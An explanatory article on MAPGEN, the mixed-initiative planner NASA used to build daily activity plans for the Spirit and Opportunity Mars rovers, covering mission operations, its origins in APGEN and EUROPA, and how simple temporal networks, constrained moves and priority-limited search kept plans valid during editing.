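# MAPGEN and Mixed-Initiative Activity Planning for NASA's Mars Rovers

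## Planning a Mars rover's day: the task and its vocabulary

MAPGEN, the Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator, is a program that NASA staff used to plan each Martian day's activities for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center in California built it around an older plan editor from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, which operated the rovers. It went into daily use when the rovers landed in January 2004. Each day a person used it to build a plan against a deadline, then had to defend that plan to scientists and engineers. Most of the published evidence about how well this worked comes from the people who built the program.

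The two rovers were identical, and they landed on opposite sides of the planet to look for signs of past water. Each had six wheels, a mast with cameras and a heat-sensing spectrometer, and an arm that carried a microscopic camera, two more spectrometers and a tool for grinding rock. Solar panels and a battery powered each rover. NASA expected each one to last about 90 sols. A sol is a Martian day, which lasts 24 hours, 39 minutes and 35 seconds, and the whole operation followed that schedule.

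### Why nobody drives a Mars rover live

A radio signal takes between 6 and 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back, depending on where the planets are. *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) points out that this delay rules out steering a Mars Exploration Rover (MER) by joystick. A driver who saw a rock ahead would be looking at an old picture, and the command to stop would reach the rover even later.

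Contact was also rare. A rover could transmit directly to Earth, but this used so much energy that most data went through satellites orbiting Mars. Barrett and colleagues count only four satellite passes a sol, each about fifteen minutes long. Between contacts, the rover had to operate without help from Earth.

The rovers worked by day, when they had sunlight, sent their results to Earth in the Martian afternoon and shut down for the night. While they were off, people on Earth studied the results and prepared a single set of commands for the whole next sol. Deborah Bass of JPL called this working "the Martian night shift" in Popular Science's *Riding Along With the Mars Rover Drivers* (2012).

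The mission's managers expected dust to build up on the solar panels and disable the rovers within months, so skipping a sol was a serious loss. Bass, Wales and Shalin (2004), in *Choosing Mars-Time*, describe a solar-powered lander as "a dying asset". Before landing, the mission compared staffing schedules on a 1,000-point scale, with 400 of the points for achieving the full scientific return. Mars time, in which shifts start 39 minutes later each Earth day, scored higher on the ability to command a rover every sol but lower on how long people could keep it up. The mission chose it anyway for the first 90 sols, and about 250 people worked this way. One of them walked into a wall after a run of such shifts and another reported falling asleep at a freeway onramp, though Bass and colleagues note that any job with long night shifts produces stories like these.

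### One commanding cycle

The overnight work, called tactical planning, covered everything done on Earth to turn a rover's latest data into commands for its next sol. Strategic planning, which covered the communications schedule and long-term goals, took place separately, on Earth time. According to Tech Briefs, the two were separated so that the tactical staff could concentrate on the deadline.

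Accounts differ slightly on how long the ground team had. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, the developers' own description of the system by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, gives 19.5 hours for ground operations during the original mission. A page from NASA's Ames Research Center gives 18, and Bass and colleagues say that the mission planned for 19. *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication*, by Parke and Mishkin (2005), who were not on the MAPGEN team, describes a process that took about 18 hours and three shifts. Some of the difference may arise because some sources count the time available and others the time used. All of these figures are very short by the standards of deep-space missions, which had traditionally taken weeks to turn data into new commands.

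The cycle began when data arrived. Engineers on the first shift checked the rover's health and worked out its position, while scientists examined the new images and spectra. This work could not be done far in advance. Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues explain in *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* that nobody can predict exactly how much energy a drive will use or what a new trench will reveal.

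Next, the scientists met in theme groups (geology, the atmosphere and so on) to propose observations. They took their proposals to the Science Operations Working Group, a two-hour meeting where scientists and engineers argued over what the rover should do. Parke and Mishkin estimate that about 66 people attended. Most of the first two shifts were there, so the people who would write the commands heard the reasons for each request.

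The result went to the Tactical Activity Planner, or TAP, who built the sol's activity plan. An activity plan is a timed list of what the rover will do, including when it drives, takes each picture, and communicates with an orbiter. The TAP merged the scientists' requests with the engineers' own needs, such as a test of how a motor's heater behaves, and fitted everything into one sol. The mission used MAPGEN for this step.

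The TAP then took the finished plan to the activity plan approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, if all went well, accepted it with small changes. The meeting was one of several safety checks that every plan had to pass before going forward. A TAP therefore had to understand a plan well enough to explain it and sign off on it.

A rover could not execute an approved plan directly. Its computer ran sequences, which are lists of low-level commands, so staff had to write or select a sequence for each activity, plus master sequences to call the others at the right times. As Barrett and colleagues describe, a wheel can slip or dig itself into ground that looks firm, so the rover planners broke each drive into short steps with checks in between. Software then simulated the combined sequences to catch timing errors and broken rules, people inspected them again,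 and the mission transmitted them. By 2009 the mission preferred to transmit after 9:30 a.m. Mars time, when Earth was above the horizon and the rover's solar panels were producing power.

How much of this time did the activity plan get? On the typical day that Parke and Mishkin charted, the science meeting ran from 19:00 to 21:00 and the second shift, which built the plan, went home at 03:15. That leaves six and a quarter hours, of which an hour went on handing over to the third shift. The kickoff of the second shift's work, the planning and the approval meeting all had to fit into the rest. Barrett and colleagues say that planning the activities of a single sol took up to four hours at first, roughly a fifth of the cycle. (By 2009, with years of practice and a spreadsheet for the rough draft, it often took under 45 minutes for as many as three sols.)

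Late data could leave even less time for planning. The mission's designers had assumed that the data needed for each decision would come directly from the rover on a fixed schedule, but most of it came through the orbiters, sometimes hours later. The team was not supposed to wait for it, but Bass and colleagues report that people often waited because they wanted to base decisions on the newest information, and then did the remaining steps in less time than planned.

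### What the plan had to satisfy

Scientists asked for more than a rover could do, and the mission encouraged them to. When they chose their observations, they had only rough estimates of the energy and time available. If they had asked only for what an estimate allowed and it turned out to be too low, the rover would have finished early with power to spare. Oversubscribing, as the developers call it, ensured there was always something to fill the sol. But somebody had to cut requests later, under time pressure, and this took negotiation. Scientists might give up an observation on one sol in return for more of the rover's time on a later one.

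Timing was the other difficulty, because activities that look independent share the same few resources. To take one picture with the panoramic camera, the rover needs its computer on, which draws a lot of power. The camera may also need its heater first, which runs for 25 minutes from 8:00 in an example from Bresina and colleagues. If the picture moves to the afternoon, the heating and the computer's time awake have to move too, and any of these may then conflict with something else. The energy supply was also uncertain, because dust in the air blocks sunlight and the amount of dust depends on the weather.

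Orbital mechanics fixed the times of the communication passes, and a rover might have to stand still during one. During the original mission, two orbiters each passed over twice a day, according to Malin Space Science Systems' *From Mars to Earth*. The passes before dawn were useful for clearing the rover's memory but drained its battery. The afternoon passes mattered more for planning. Any image the team needed to plan the next sol had to be taken early enough, and be small enough, to be sent before the planning shift began, so the rover had to finish driving early enough to photograph the place where it stopped.

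Even then, the amount of data that got through depended on the orbiter's path across the sky and the direction the rover was facing. NASA's *Managing Rover-Orbiter Relay Link Prediction Variability* (2006), an entry in the agency's lessons-learned file, records that the gap between predicted and actual data volume affected daily planning for both driving and science.

Besides these physical limits, plans had to respect two sorts of rules. Flight rules were safety rules that stayed the same from sol to sol; one prohibited a rover from moving its arm while driving. Every plan had to obey them in day-to-day planning, although Barrett and colleagues say that the mission could formally waive one in limited circumstances. A waiver might make sense if analysis showed that the rule did not apply, or if a rover was already in trouble and breaking the rule was less risky than following it.

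Daily constraints are timing requirements that the scientists set for activities in one sol's plan. For instance, several measurements of how clear the air is might have to be at least 30 minutes apart, or two readings within 10 minutes of each other. These constraints could not be programmed in ahead of time because they depended on the scientists' goals that day, and getting one wrong could make an observation worthless. The NASA Ames page gives the example of three images taken an hour apart to measure change in the atmosphere, which are useless unless all three are taken at the right times. According to the same page, a plan often had more than 100 constraints, too many for the scientists to keep in their heads.

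A scientist's single request broke down into smaller activities, and flight rules could forbid overlaps between those too. Bresina and colleagues report that a single conflict, traced back through a plan, could involve hundreds of constraints. Checking that many by eye in a few hours would have been difficult.

### From hand-built plans to mixed initiative

Before MAPGEN, spacecraft teams mostly planned by hand. They used software to simulate a plan and list the flight rules it broke. JPL's plan editor, which several earlier missions had used, worked this way. Each activity had a fixed time, and the editor could not record that one activity must follow another. It could calculate that a plan would use too much power but could not propose a repair, so the planner moved an activity, ran the simulation again and checked what the move had broken.

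That works when a team has weeks. The TAP had only a few hours, and requests changed late in the day, so there was not enough time for repairs that set off further repairs. This created an opportunity for automated planning, in which software searches for a valid arrangement of activities by itself. In the textbook version, an operator enters the goals and waits for a complete plan.

The MAPGEN team instead chose mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program both add to and change the same plan. ICAPS's *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005), part of the main research conference on automated planning, described the goal as combining the strengths of people and computers so that together they do better than either alone. Some mixed-initiative systems interrupt their users to ask for help, but MAPGEN did not. It enforced the constraints continuously in the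 background and built parts of a plan only when the TAP told it to.

Bresina and colleagues give two reasons for the choice. One is that the TAP had to defend the plan at the approval meeting, which required being able to analyse it. In early user tests, people found a plan built entirely by the program too hard to analyse in the time they had. The developers are the only source for those tests and report the finding without figures, but it fits with how the mission worked, since the TAP was responsible for the plan.

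The second reason was that the developers did not think they could write down, in a form the program could use, everything that makes one valid plan better than another. Scientists had views about which observations they would least mind losing if some had to be dropped. Engineers cared about how the battery's charge rose and fell over the sol, and about how hard a plan would be to turn into command sequences. The developers left these judgements to the scientists and engineers, who already made them.

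## Building MAPGEN from two existing systems, 1998–2003

When the Mars Exploration Rover mission needed a daily planning tool, NASA already had two programs that each did part of the job. Earlier spacecraft teams had built and checked their plans by hand in the Activity Plan Generator (APGEN), an editor from JPL. EUROPA, a planner from NASA Ames, could assemble a plan automatically from a set of requests and rules. MAPGEN combined the two, and the difference in how they handled time shaped much of how it worked.

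### How the mission came to adopt an automated planner

SpaceNews reported after the landing that NASA's Computing, Information and Communications Technology Program had paid $3.25 million for MAPGEN's development, which took three years. The programme developed technology for space and aviation in general. If the three years ended at about the time of the landing, work began around 2001.

In *MAPGEN* (2004), an article in IEEE Intelligent Systems, the developers explain that the project chose the tool for scientific return, to make the best use of the rovers' instruments within the available resources. The ground team would also have to work quickly. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues (2003), in *MAPGEN Planner*, expected everything from decoding a rover's data to transmitting its next commands to happen within 14 hours. Accounts from after the landing give the team 18 hours or more, so the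 developers were preparing for a tighter schedule than the mission got.

The same 2004 article calls MAPGEN the first system based on artificial intelligence to control a space platform on another planet's surface. "Control" overstates its role, since MAPGEN ran on Earth, not on the rovers.

### APGEN, the plan editor

APGEN showed a plan as a timeline, with a bar for each activity from its start to its end. Maldague, Page and Chase (2005), in *APGEN Version 5.0*, describe how a user could add, delete or change activities with the mouse and keyboard and see resource use on graphs. Plain text files defined the types of activity, the resources and the limits on them. To prepare APGEN for a new spacecraft, staff wrote a new set of these definitions, which JPL called an adaptation.

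APGEN's database stored activities at fixed times, with no links between them. A user could ask APGEN to break an activity down into its parts, but the breakdown did not depend on the rest of the plan.

APGEN calculated the state of each resource by forward simulation, working through the activities in time order from the beginning of the plan. Some resources were simple, such as whether a device was on or off, and others were complicated numerical quantities. The user could then ask for a list of the flight rules that the plan broke.

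This checking was passive. Ai-Chang and colleagues illustrate the difference between passive and active checking with a picture that a rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. A passive editor lets the user schedule the picture at any time and reports a violation only afterwards. An active editor prevents the user from dragging the picture past 10:30.

Accounts differ on how much planning APGEN could automate. Maldague and colleagues describe a second mode in which APGEN created a plan automatically, without overcommitting resources, for the user to adjust by hand. Bresina and colleagues state that APGEN could not reason about the problems it found to help fix them. The brief by Maldague and colleagues describes version 5.0 and appeared a year after the landing, which may explain some of the difference, but JPL staff had already presented APGEN as a "semi-automated" tool at a 1997 workshop.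 Perhaps the automatic mode dealt with resource limits and little else. It still would not have helped much with a scientist's request for two readings within ten minutes of each other, because APGEN's database could not hold that request.

Bresina and colleagues report that using APGEN as the front end, the part that the user sees and works with, was one of the requirements for bringing automated planning into the mission. The reasons were probably practical. JPL ran the rovers, and APGEN was its established tool. APGEN was also designed to work with the software that turned approved plans into timed commands. A research team offering a new planner would have had a much harder time persuading the mission to adopt it if that had also meant replacing APGEN and its connection to that software.

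### EUROPA and the planner on Deep Space 1

EUROPA stands for Extendable Uniform Remote Operations Planning Architecture. It descends from a planner that NASA tested on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in 1998 to try out new technology. In May 1999 the probe ran the Remote Agent, an experimental control system that combined this planner with two other components and operated the spacecraft without step-by-step commands from Earth. Jónsson, Morris and colleagues report in *Next Generation Remote Agent Planner* that the system generated plans for firing the ion engine, turning the spacecraft and taking pictures, carried them out safely, and coped with faults that the experimenters introduced on purpose.

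The planner that flew on Deep Space 1 in May 1999 was an earlier version of EUROPA only in a loose sense, although SpaceNews described it that way. Jónsson and colleagues had completely redesigned the planner and rewritten it in C++, but the new code was almost finished and still being tested, so its predecessor flew. Bresina and colleagues cite the 1999 redesign work as a source for EUROPA. EUROPA therefore inherited the approach and some of the people from Deep Space 1. Ari Jónsson, Paul Morris and Kanna Rajan worked on the redesign and then on MAPGEN.

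The approach addressed difficulties that most planning research at the time had not. A spacecraft does several things at once, its activities interfere with each other, and its power, fuel and data storage are limited. It is also hard to know exactly how long some activities will take. If a plan gives each task a fixed time, the planner must either leave large gaps, which wastes time, or small ones, so that a slight delay makes the plan fail. Jónsson and colleagues avoided this by letting the planner set bounds on when things happen and tie the start of one task to the end of another.

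They represented the spacecraft as a set of components, each with its own timeline. At any moment the engine is either thrusting or off, and the camera is off, ready or taking a picture. Rules connect the timelines. In their example, engine vibration would spoil a photograph of an asteroid, so the engine must be off the whole time the camera is taking the picture. The spacecraft must also point at the asteroid throughout, and the camera must be ready immediately before and after.

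These rules could include numbers. The relation "before[10,20]" means that one activity must end 10 to 20 time units before another starts. Rules could also relate the properties of a single activity. For recording data, these were the amount stored at the start (*s*), the recording rate (*r*), the duration (*d*) and the amount stored at the end (*e*). They had to satisfy *s* + *rd* = *e*, and neither *s* nor *e* could exceed the storage capacity.

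A plan under construction could be incomplete in four ways. Some variables might have no value yet, some activities might have no place on a timeline, something required by a rule might be missing, or the constraints together might be impossible to satisfy. Fixing one of these problems could cause another, so the planner had to search. The original Deep Space 1 planner could search only by backtracking, which means making choices one after another and undoing them at a dead end. The redesign reduced all decisions to three operations that any search method could use: putting an activity on a timeline, taking one off, or changing the values a variable may have.

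Jónsson and colleagues wanted this freedom so that they could try faster kinds of search. It also suited a program that people would edit, since a person moving a picture to the afternoon makes the same sort of change as a search algorithm. Ai-Chang and colleagues note that the approach allows arbitrary changes to a plan and so supports changes by users. But EUROPA could not work out the consequences of constraints in a plan that already contained a violation, so the MAPGEN team had to add a way of repairing plans after a user's edits.

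Deep Space 1 was good evidence that this kind of planning could produce workable plans for a real spacecraft. It was much weaker evidence that the approach would work for the rovers, because nobody on the ground had to revise Deep Space 1's plans during a meeting or explain them to scientists.

### How a heater becomes a set of variables

Bresina and colleagues use the panoramic camera's heater to show how EUROPA represents an activity. Suppose that the heater has to be on for 25 minutes from 8:00. One way to write this is as a fixed statement:

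holds(8:00, 8:25, pan-cam-htr(on, 0:25))

EUROPA puts a variable in place of each value:

holds(*s*, *e*, pan-cam-htr(*state*, *dur*))

Here *s* is the start, *e* is the end, *state* is whether the heater is on, and *dur* is how long the activity lasts. The original values become separate constraints: *s* = 8:00, *e* = 8:25, *state* = on and *dur* = 0:25. In Jónsson and colleagues' scheme, every activity also has the constraint *s* + *dur* = *e*.

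The two versions describe the same thing, but the second lets a person or program remove one constraint and leave the others alone. Without the constraints *s* = 8:00 and *e* = 8:25, the heater still has to run for 25 minutes but can do so at any time.

Other activities then narrow the possible times. Ai-Chang and colleagues give a rule that the camera must be on and warmed up before any picture. In their example, a picture must happen between 10:10 and 10:30. If, for simplicity, heating ends exactly when the picture begins, at time *p*, then *e* = *p* and *s* = *p* − 25 minutes. The heater can therefore start at any time from 9:45 to 10:05. If a scientist then asks for the picture no earlier than 10:20, the heater's earliest start automatically moves to 9:55.

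A flexible plan gives activities a range of permitted start times. On Deep Space 1, these ranges absorbed delays while the spacecraft carried out its plan. The rovers received ordinary command sequences, so MAPGEN instead used the ranges to give the Tactical Activity Planner (TAP) room to move activities while building the plan.

### Joining the two programs

Bresina and colleagues divide MAPGEN into five main components, some of which already existed. Most of the new work went into connecting APGEN and EUROPA, extending APGEN's display so that users could call on the planner, and developing the search. The rovers' scientists always asked for too much, so the search had to be able to give up on a request. The developers added priorities and time limits, which let the program drop a low-priority activity without first trying every possible arrangement.

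The developers kept the two plan databases separate. APGEN's held one time for each activity, and EUROPA's held variables and constraints. Software called a synchronizer kept the two in agreement, and a change could begin on either side. When a TAP moved a bar on the screen, for instance, EUROPA had to receive the change and adjust any dependent activities, and the results had to go back to APGEN for display. Since APGEN could show only one time for each activity, the system had to choose a single schedule from the many that EUROPA's time ranges permitted. It chose one close to what the user already had.

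APGEN still modelled resources such as energy by simulation, while EUROPA handled timing and dependencies between activities, using a model of the rovers' activities, states and rules. *MAPGEN*, a demonstration paper by Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues from after the landing, gives the example that any drive requires the rover's computer to be on. When a TAP added a drive, EUROPA could also add the computer's time to the plan. The model also included flight rules that forbade two activities from overlapping. For those, the planning software had to choose which activity went first, and it recorded its choice as an expedient constraint.

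This arrangement let the mission keep a familiar tool but required it to maintain two descriptions of the same rover. Anyone who changed an activity's definition in APGEN's adaptation presumably had to make sure that EUROPA's model still matched it.

### The Constraint Editor

The rover model could contain only general rules, but many constraints applied to one activity on one sol. In the demonstration paper, for example, a drive named Drive-To-Big-Rock had to finish by 13:30 local Mars time. Someone had to enter these constraints each sol, and APGEN's display, which was built for editing activities, gave them no good way to do it.

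The developers therefore built a separate program, the Constraint Editor. It read in a plan's activities and existing constraints, let the user add, change or delete constraints, and passed the new set to MAPGEN. Bresina and colleagues describe a separate tool as the expedient choice. The editor was a late addition. The developers list it as new since their demonstration at the ICAPS planning conference in 2003, the year the rovers launched.

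Other parts of the program were unfinished in 2003. Ai-Chang and colleagues wanted to give users better control over when it enforced its constraints. They also wanted it to plan activities so that the camera mast turned as little as possible, because they expected the mast's rotation mechanism to have a limited life. The program could show which rule required a supporting activity, but the developers were still working on explanations of why planning had failed or why a plan used too much of a resource.

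### What the user tests changed

Users tested MAPGEN many times before the landing, and the developers revised it after each round while the rest of the mission's ground software was also changing. Bresina and colleagues report that plans built entirely by machine proved too hard to analyse in the early tests, so the TAPs preferred to build a plan in small pieces that they could understand.

This would help at the approval meeting, where a scientist might ask why an observation was missing. If the program had arranged the whole sol in one operation, the answer could depend on dozens of placements the TAP had not made. A TAP who had added requests a few at a time would have seen the plan fill up and would know which additions had left no room for the missing observation.

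The developers responded by letting the TAP choose how much to automate. A TAP could select several requests and have the program fit them into the existing plan without breaking any rules, or ask for one activity near a particular time. This also gave the TAP a complete plan at almost any point, which is useful when a deadline is close. The developers kept a command for planning everything at once, though TAPs rarely used it in flight.

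Only the developers reported these tests, but they were researchers in automated planning and had little reason to invent a finding that users could not work with a fully automatic plan. The cause of the users' difficulty is less certain. The program's explanations were still unfinished in 2003, so the testers may have had trouble partly because they could not see the reasons for the program's choices. Better explanations might have made an automatic plan easier to defend.

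### What the developers could not encode

The second obstacle was that the program had no full description of a good plan, which explanations would not have fixed. Bresina and colleagues thought that even with such a description, it would be infeasible for the program to use all that knowledge effectively. A search that weighed every preference would still have had to finish while the TAP waited.

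Scientists had preferences about when to make observations as well as which ones to cut. MAPGEN's priorities could capture some of this by marking one request as more important than another, but they were poorly suited to combinations of cuts. If two observations measure much the same thing, losing either is a small loss but losing both is serious, and separate priorities cannot express that. Listing the combinations does not work either, because ten requests can be kept or dropped in 1,024 ways and the scientists' goals changed every sol.

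Bresina and colleagues considered the qualities of the plan as a whole even harder. The battery's charge over the sol and the work of writing the command sequences depend on more than any single activity. Two plans could contain the same observations and obey every flight rule, while one left the battery low for much of the afternoon and the other made the sequencing team's job far more complicated. A search that aimed to fit in as many observations as possible would rate them equally.

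## How MAPGEN keeps a plan valid while a person edits it

Scientists and engineers judged which valid plan was best, and MAPGEN kept the plan valid while they changed it. When a TAP dragged a picture from the morning to the afternoon, the program moved the activities that depended on it, changed the rest of the plan as little as it could, and stopped the drag where no valid arrangement remained. This had to happen while the TAP watched the screen. The program was fast enough because it stored the plan's timing in a form it could check quickly and could end its search for a good plan before trying every possibility.

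### Time points and the distances between them

That form is the simple temporal network, which Dechter, Meiri and Pearl described in 1991. It consists of time points and constraints. A time point is a moment that may not have a definite clock time yet, such as the start or end of an activity. A constraint limits the distance between two time points, *x* and *y*:

*a* ≤ *y* − *x* ≤ *b*

If two pictures of the atmosphere must start at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, then *a* is 30 and *b* is 360. For an activity that lasts exactly 15 minutes, *x* is its start, *y* is its end, and *a* and *b* are both 15. If there is no upper limit, *b* is infinite.

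Clock times fit the same pattern when they are measured from a time point that stands for zero on the clock. Bresina and Morris (2006) call this point the origin in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies*. If the clock starts at midnight, a picture that may not begin before 10:10 must begin at least 610 minutes after the origin.

*Recent Advances in Temporal Networks for Planning and Scheduling* (Hunsberger, 2023) splits each constraint into two one-sided limits, so the formula above becomes *y* − *x* ≤ *b* and *x* − *y* ≤ −*a*. These limits can be added together. If *x* comes at most 30 minutes after *w*, and *y* comes at most 40 minutes after *x*, then *y* comes at most 70 minutes after *w*, even though nobody entered that limit. Propagation means adding limits this way until none can get any tighter.

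Hunsberger's example is a trip from New York to Rome. The traveller must leave after 4 p.m. on 8 June, spend at least five days in Rome, and be home by 10 p.m. on 18 June. The stay in Rome must therefore begin by 10 p.m. on 13 June. The example sets no minimum flight time, so the traveller must also leave New York by then. Propagation derives this departure deadline from the other constraints.

After propagation, every time point has an earliest and a latest permitted time. Bresina and colleagues explain that every time between those limits belongs to at least one complete schedule that satisfies all the constraints. A TAP can therefore place one activity anywhere in its permitted range without making the rest of the plan impossible. The program has to propagate again after each choice, because the time chosen for one activity may rule out times that were permitted for another.

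The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for this calculation, takes at most about as many steps as the number of time points multiplied by the number of constraints. For a network with 1,000 time points and 5,000 constraints, that is about five million small steps, which a 2004 computer could finish in well under a second.

### Turning "never at the same time" into an order

A simple temporal network cannot express a flight rule that forbids two activities from overlapping, because all the network's constraints must hold at once and the rule allows either order. For example, a rover may not move its arm while driving, but it can do either one first. If the drive lasts from 11:00 to 12:00, the arm can move before 11:00 or after 12:00. The network stores only the earliest and latest time for each event, so it cannot represent the gap between those two periods.

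MAPGEN worked around this by adding expedient constraints. For example, it might require the drive to end before the arm starts moving, even though the flight rule would also have allowed the arm to finish before the drive starts. The program picked the order by rules of thumb and could reverse it later in the same search if it led to a dead end.

The network also contained model constraints, which were part of MAPGEN's description of the rover and applied on every sol. These included the flight rules and the links between an activity and its smaller parts. Scientists supplied the daily constraints. Bresina and Morris also describe the pin constraint, with which a TAP fixed an activity in place. TAPs mostly pinned engineering activities such as communication passes, but they also pinned scientific observations when fine-tuning a plan.

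Propagation treats all of these the same way, as limits on a distance. Their source matters when the program has to make room for something. It can reverse an order that it chose, but it cannot drop a scientist's requirement of 30 minutes between two pictures.

Choosing the order of activities is the hard part of planning. Ten activities that cannot overlap can go in 3,628,800 different orders, and each order produces a different network. The program can check any one network quickly, but it cannot check them all while somebody waits, so MAPGEN needed a search as well as a way of checking constraints.

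### Choosing the schedule to display

Settling the orders produced a flexible plan, in which most activities could still move within a range of times. MAPGEN chose the one schedule shown on APGEN's timeline by staying close to the reference schedule, a list of preferred times for the activities. The reference schedule did not have to be valid. For example, it could put two activities at the same time when a flight rule forbade them to overlap.

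The first reference schedule of the day came from the scientists' requests, which gave each activity a start time. These times could be fairly arbitrary. For instance, scientists could set every start to the hour of greatest solar power to draw activities towards it (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006, *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences*). MAPGEN then solved an easier version of the planning problem, with the daily constraints but without the flight rules, and chose the solution closest to the requested times. After that, the schedule on the screen was the reference schedule for the next change.

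To turn a flexible plan into one schedule, the program repeated the following steps:

1. Take a time point and look up its time in the reference schedule.
2. If the network permits that time, use it. If the time is too early, use the earliest permitted time, and if it is too late, use the latest.
3. Propagate the choice, which may narrow the ranges of the remaining time points.
4. Go on to the next time point, until every one has a time.

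For example, suppose a plan has two activities, T1 and T2, and T1 must finish before T2 starts. T1 lasts 15 minutes, may start at any time from 15 to 25, and has a preferred start of 20. T2 may start at any time from 30 to 45 and has a preferred start of 30. The preferred times conflict because if T1 starts at 20, it ends at 35, after T2's preferred start.

The program places T1 first, at its preferred start of 20, because that time is permitted. Propagation then moves T2's earliest start from 30 to 35. The program therefore places T2 at 35, the permitted time closest to its preferred start of 30.

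| Stage | T1 can start | T2 can start |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible plan | 15 to 25 | 30 to 45 |
| After T1 goes to 20 | 20 | 35 to 45 |
| Schedule on the screen | 20 | 35 |

If the program had taken T2 first, T2 would have started at 30 and T1 at 15. Either way, one activity ends up five minutes from its preferred time, so the order doesn't affect the total change in this example, but it can in others. Suppose three activities can run at the same time, all prefer to start at 30, and all have to wait for T1. If the program takes T1 first, it moves the other three by five minutes each, but if it takes those three first, it moves only T1. Because the procedure gives each activity the best time still available when its turn comes, it doesn't always find the schedule with the smallest total change, but it needs only one pass through the plan.

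The fixed times in the right-hand columns were only for display. MAPGEN kept the flexible plan underneath, with its full ranges, and used it for the next edit.

### Dragging an activity

Suppose the TAP now drags T2 from 35 to 30. MAPGEN allows the move because T2 can still start at any time from 30 to 45 in the flexible plan, even though the screen shows T1 starting at 20, which appears to leave no room. With T2 at 30, T1 must start by 15, so the program moves it there from 20, its time in the reference schedule.

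This operation is called a constrained move. While the TAP drags an activity, MAPGEN keeps it within its permitted range, so T2 will not go earlier than 30. When the TAP lets go, MAPGEN updates every activity that depends on the new position. To the TAP, T2 appears to have pushed T1 until T1 could go no further.

Because the reference schedule follows the plan, T1's time in it is now 15. If the TAP later drags T2 to 40, T1 could go back to 20, but under the procedure above it stays at 15. This keeps an activity from jumping when somebody edits a different part of the plan, but the reference schedule no longer contains the start the scientist originally asked for. To restore that start, someone has to remember it and move T1 by hand. A TAP could pin an activity to protect it from such pushes.

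A constrained move preserves the order of activities, so the TAP cannot use it to put T2 before T1. For this, MAPGEN had a second operation, the super-move, which dropped the expedient constraints during the drag. Suppose T2 lasts 10 minutes and only the program's choice of order prevents it from starting before 30. With a super-move, the TAP can put T2 at 10. T2 then ends at 20, and T1 has to start at 20 or later.

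The super-move lifts only the program's own choices. If a scientist had asked for T1 to come first because T2 measured the surface that T1 had brushed clean, the order would be a daily constraint and the super-move would not lift it. The TAP would have to change it in the Constraint Editor, preferably after asking the scientist.

### When no schedule is possible

MAPGEN would detect an impossible plan if T1 and T2 kept their original limits but T2 also had to start by 28. T2 has to wait for T1 to end, and T1 cannot end before 30 because it cannot start before 15 and lasts 15 minutes.

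The network finds the contradiction by adding up limits around a loop. T2 starts at most 28 minutes after the origin. T1 starts at least 15 minutes before T2, so T1 starts at most 28 − 15 = 13 minutes after the origin. But the origin is at least 15 minutes before T1. The sum around the loop is

28 − 15 − 15 = −2

The loop begins and ends at the origin, so the result would place the origin at least two minutes before itself. A loop like this is a negative cycle. Hunsberger gives the general result, which goes back to Dechter and colleagues, that a simple temporal network has a solution if and only if it contains no negative cycle.

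The constraints around the loop form a nogood, a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together. Here they are T2's latest start, T1's duration together with the rule that T2 waits for it, and T1's earliest start. If any one of the three is removed, the other two can be satisfied. The total around the loop also gives the size of the conflict, so starting T1 two minutes earlier, shortening it by two minutes, or letting T2 start at 30 would each resolve it.

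Bresina and Morris prefer to add up the minimum distances, which reverses the sign of the loop's total (15 + 15 − 28 = +2). They find that this version leads more naturally to the explanation that there is "no room", because something that takes at least 30 minutes has to fit into 28.

Extracting a nogood from a simple temporal network is fast. Bresina and Morris note that for constraint problems in general it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Choosing the best repair is much harder than finding a conflict. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Simple Temporal Problems* proves that finding the largest set of constraints that can all hold together is NP-hard even for these simple networks.

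MAPGEN's Constraint Editor showed the user one nogood, waited for the user to fix it, and then showed another if the network was still inconsistent. It did not try to find the largest consistent set of constraints. This is sensible because the scientists might not want to keep that set. For example, keeping three constraints that protect minor measurements could mean dropping the one that protects the most important measurement of the sol.

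Outside the Constraint Editor, MAPGEN mostly used inconsistency to find how far an activity could be dragged and to detect failed choices during the search. A nogood (a set of conflicting constraints) from a real rover plan was often too long for a TAP to use.

### How the search adds activities

MAPGEN had three commands for adding activities from the hopper automatically. They gave the same kind of search different amounts of work:

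- *Plan everything* tried to fit in every request in the hopper.
- *Plan selected goals* tried to add only the requests that the TAP had selected, and it could put them anywhere in the existing plan.
- *Place selected goals* added one activity as close as possible to a time that the TAP had chosen. The search treated this time as guidance, so the activity could end up somewhere else.

Requests entered the search in order of priority. Bresina and colleagues report that the scientists used five priority levels, and that one activity at a given level took precedence over any number of activities at lower levels. A single top-priority spectrometer reading would therefore be chosen over a dozen lower-priority pictures competing for the same two hours. This rule was easy to compute and gave the TAP a simple explanation for why the reading was in the plan, but it didn't account for the possibility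 that scientists might prefer the dozen pictures.

For each request, the program began enforcing the activity's own constraints. If these already contradicted the plan, the attempt failed before the program considered any position for the activity. Otherwise, the program added whatever the activity needed, such as time with the rover's computer on, and dealt with the forbidden overlaps. For each overlap, it first tried the order that kept the activities closest to their times in the reference schedule. If that schedule had a drive at 11:00 and an arm movement at 13:00, the program would first try putting the drive before the arm movement. It then propagated the result and continued.

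When a choice left some activity with no permitted time, the program backtracked, meaning it undid an earlier choice and tried a different one. EUROPA could skip back over choices unrelated to the failure instead of always undoing the most recent one. Even so, the program might have to rule out thousands of combinations before finding that a request could not fit.

MAPGEN limited this by capping how much backtracking each activity could cause, based on the activity's priority. When the search reached the cap, the program rejected the activity and went on to the next. It could also drop lower-priority activities to make room for a more important one. A time limit on the whole search ensured that the TAP got an answer even when many requests were difficult. If the search stopped early, any partly planned activity, such as one with its heater in the plan but no time for its picture, had to be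 removed before the TAP could use the result.

Because of the allowance, an activity's priority affected both when the program tried to place it and how long it kept trying. High-priority requests went first, when the plan was emptiest, and got more attempts than low-priority ones.

#### Allowing for requests still in the hopper

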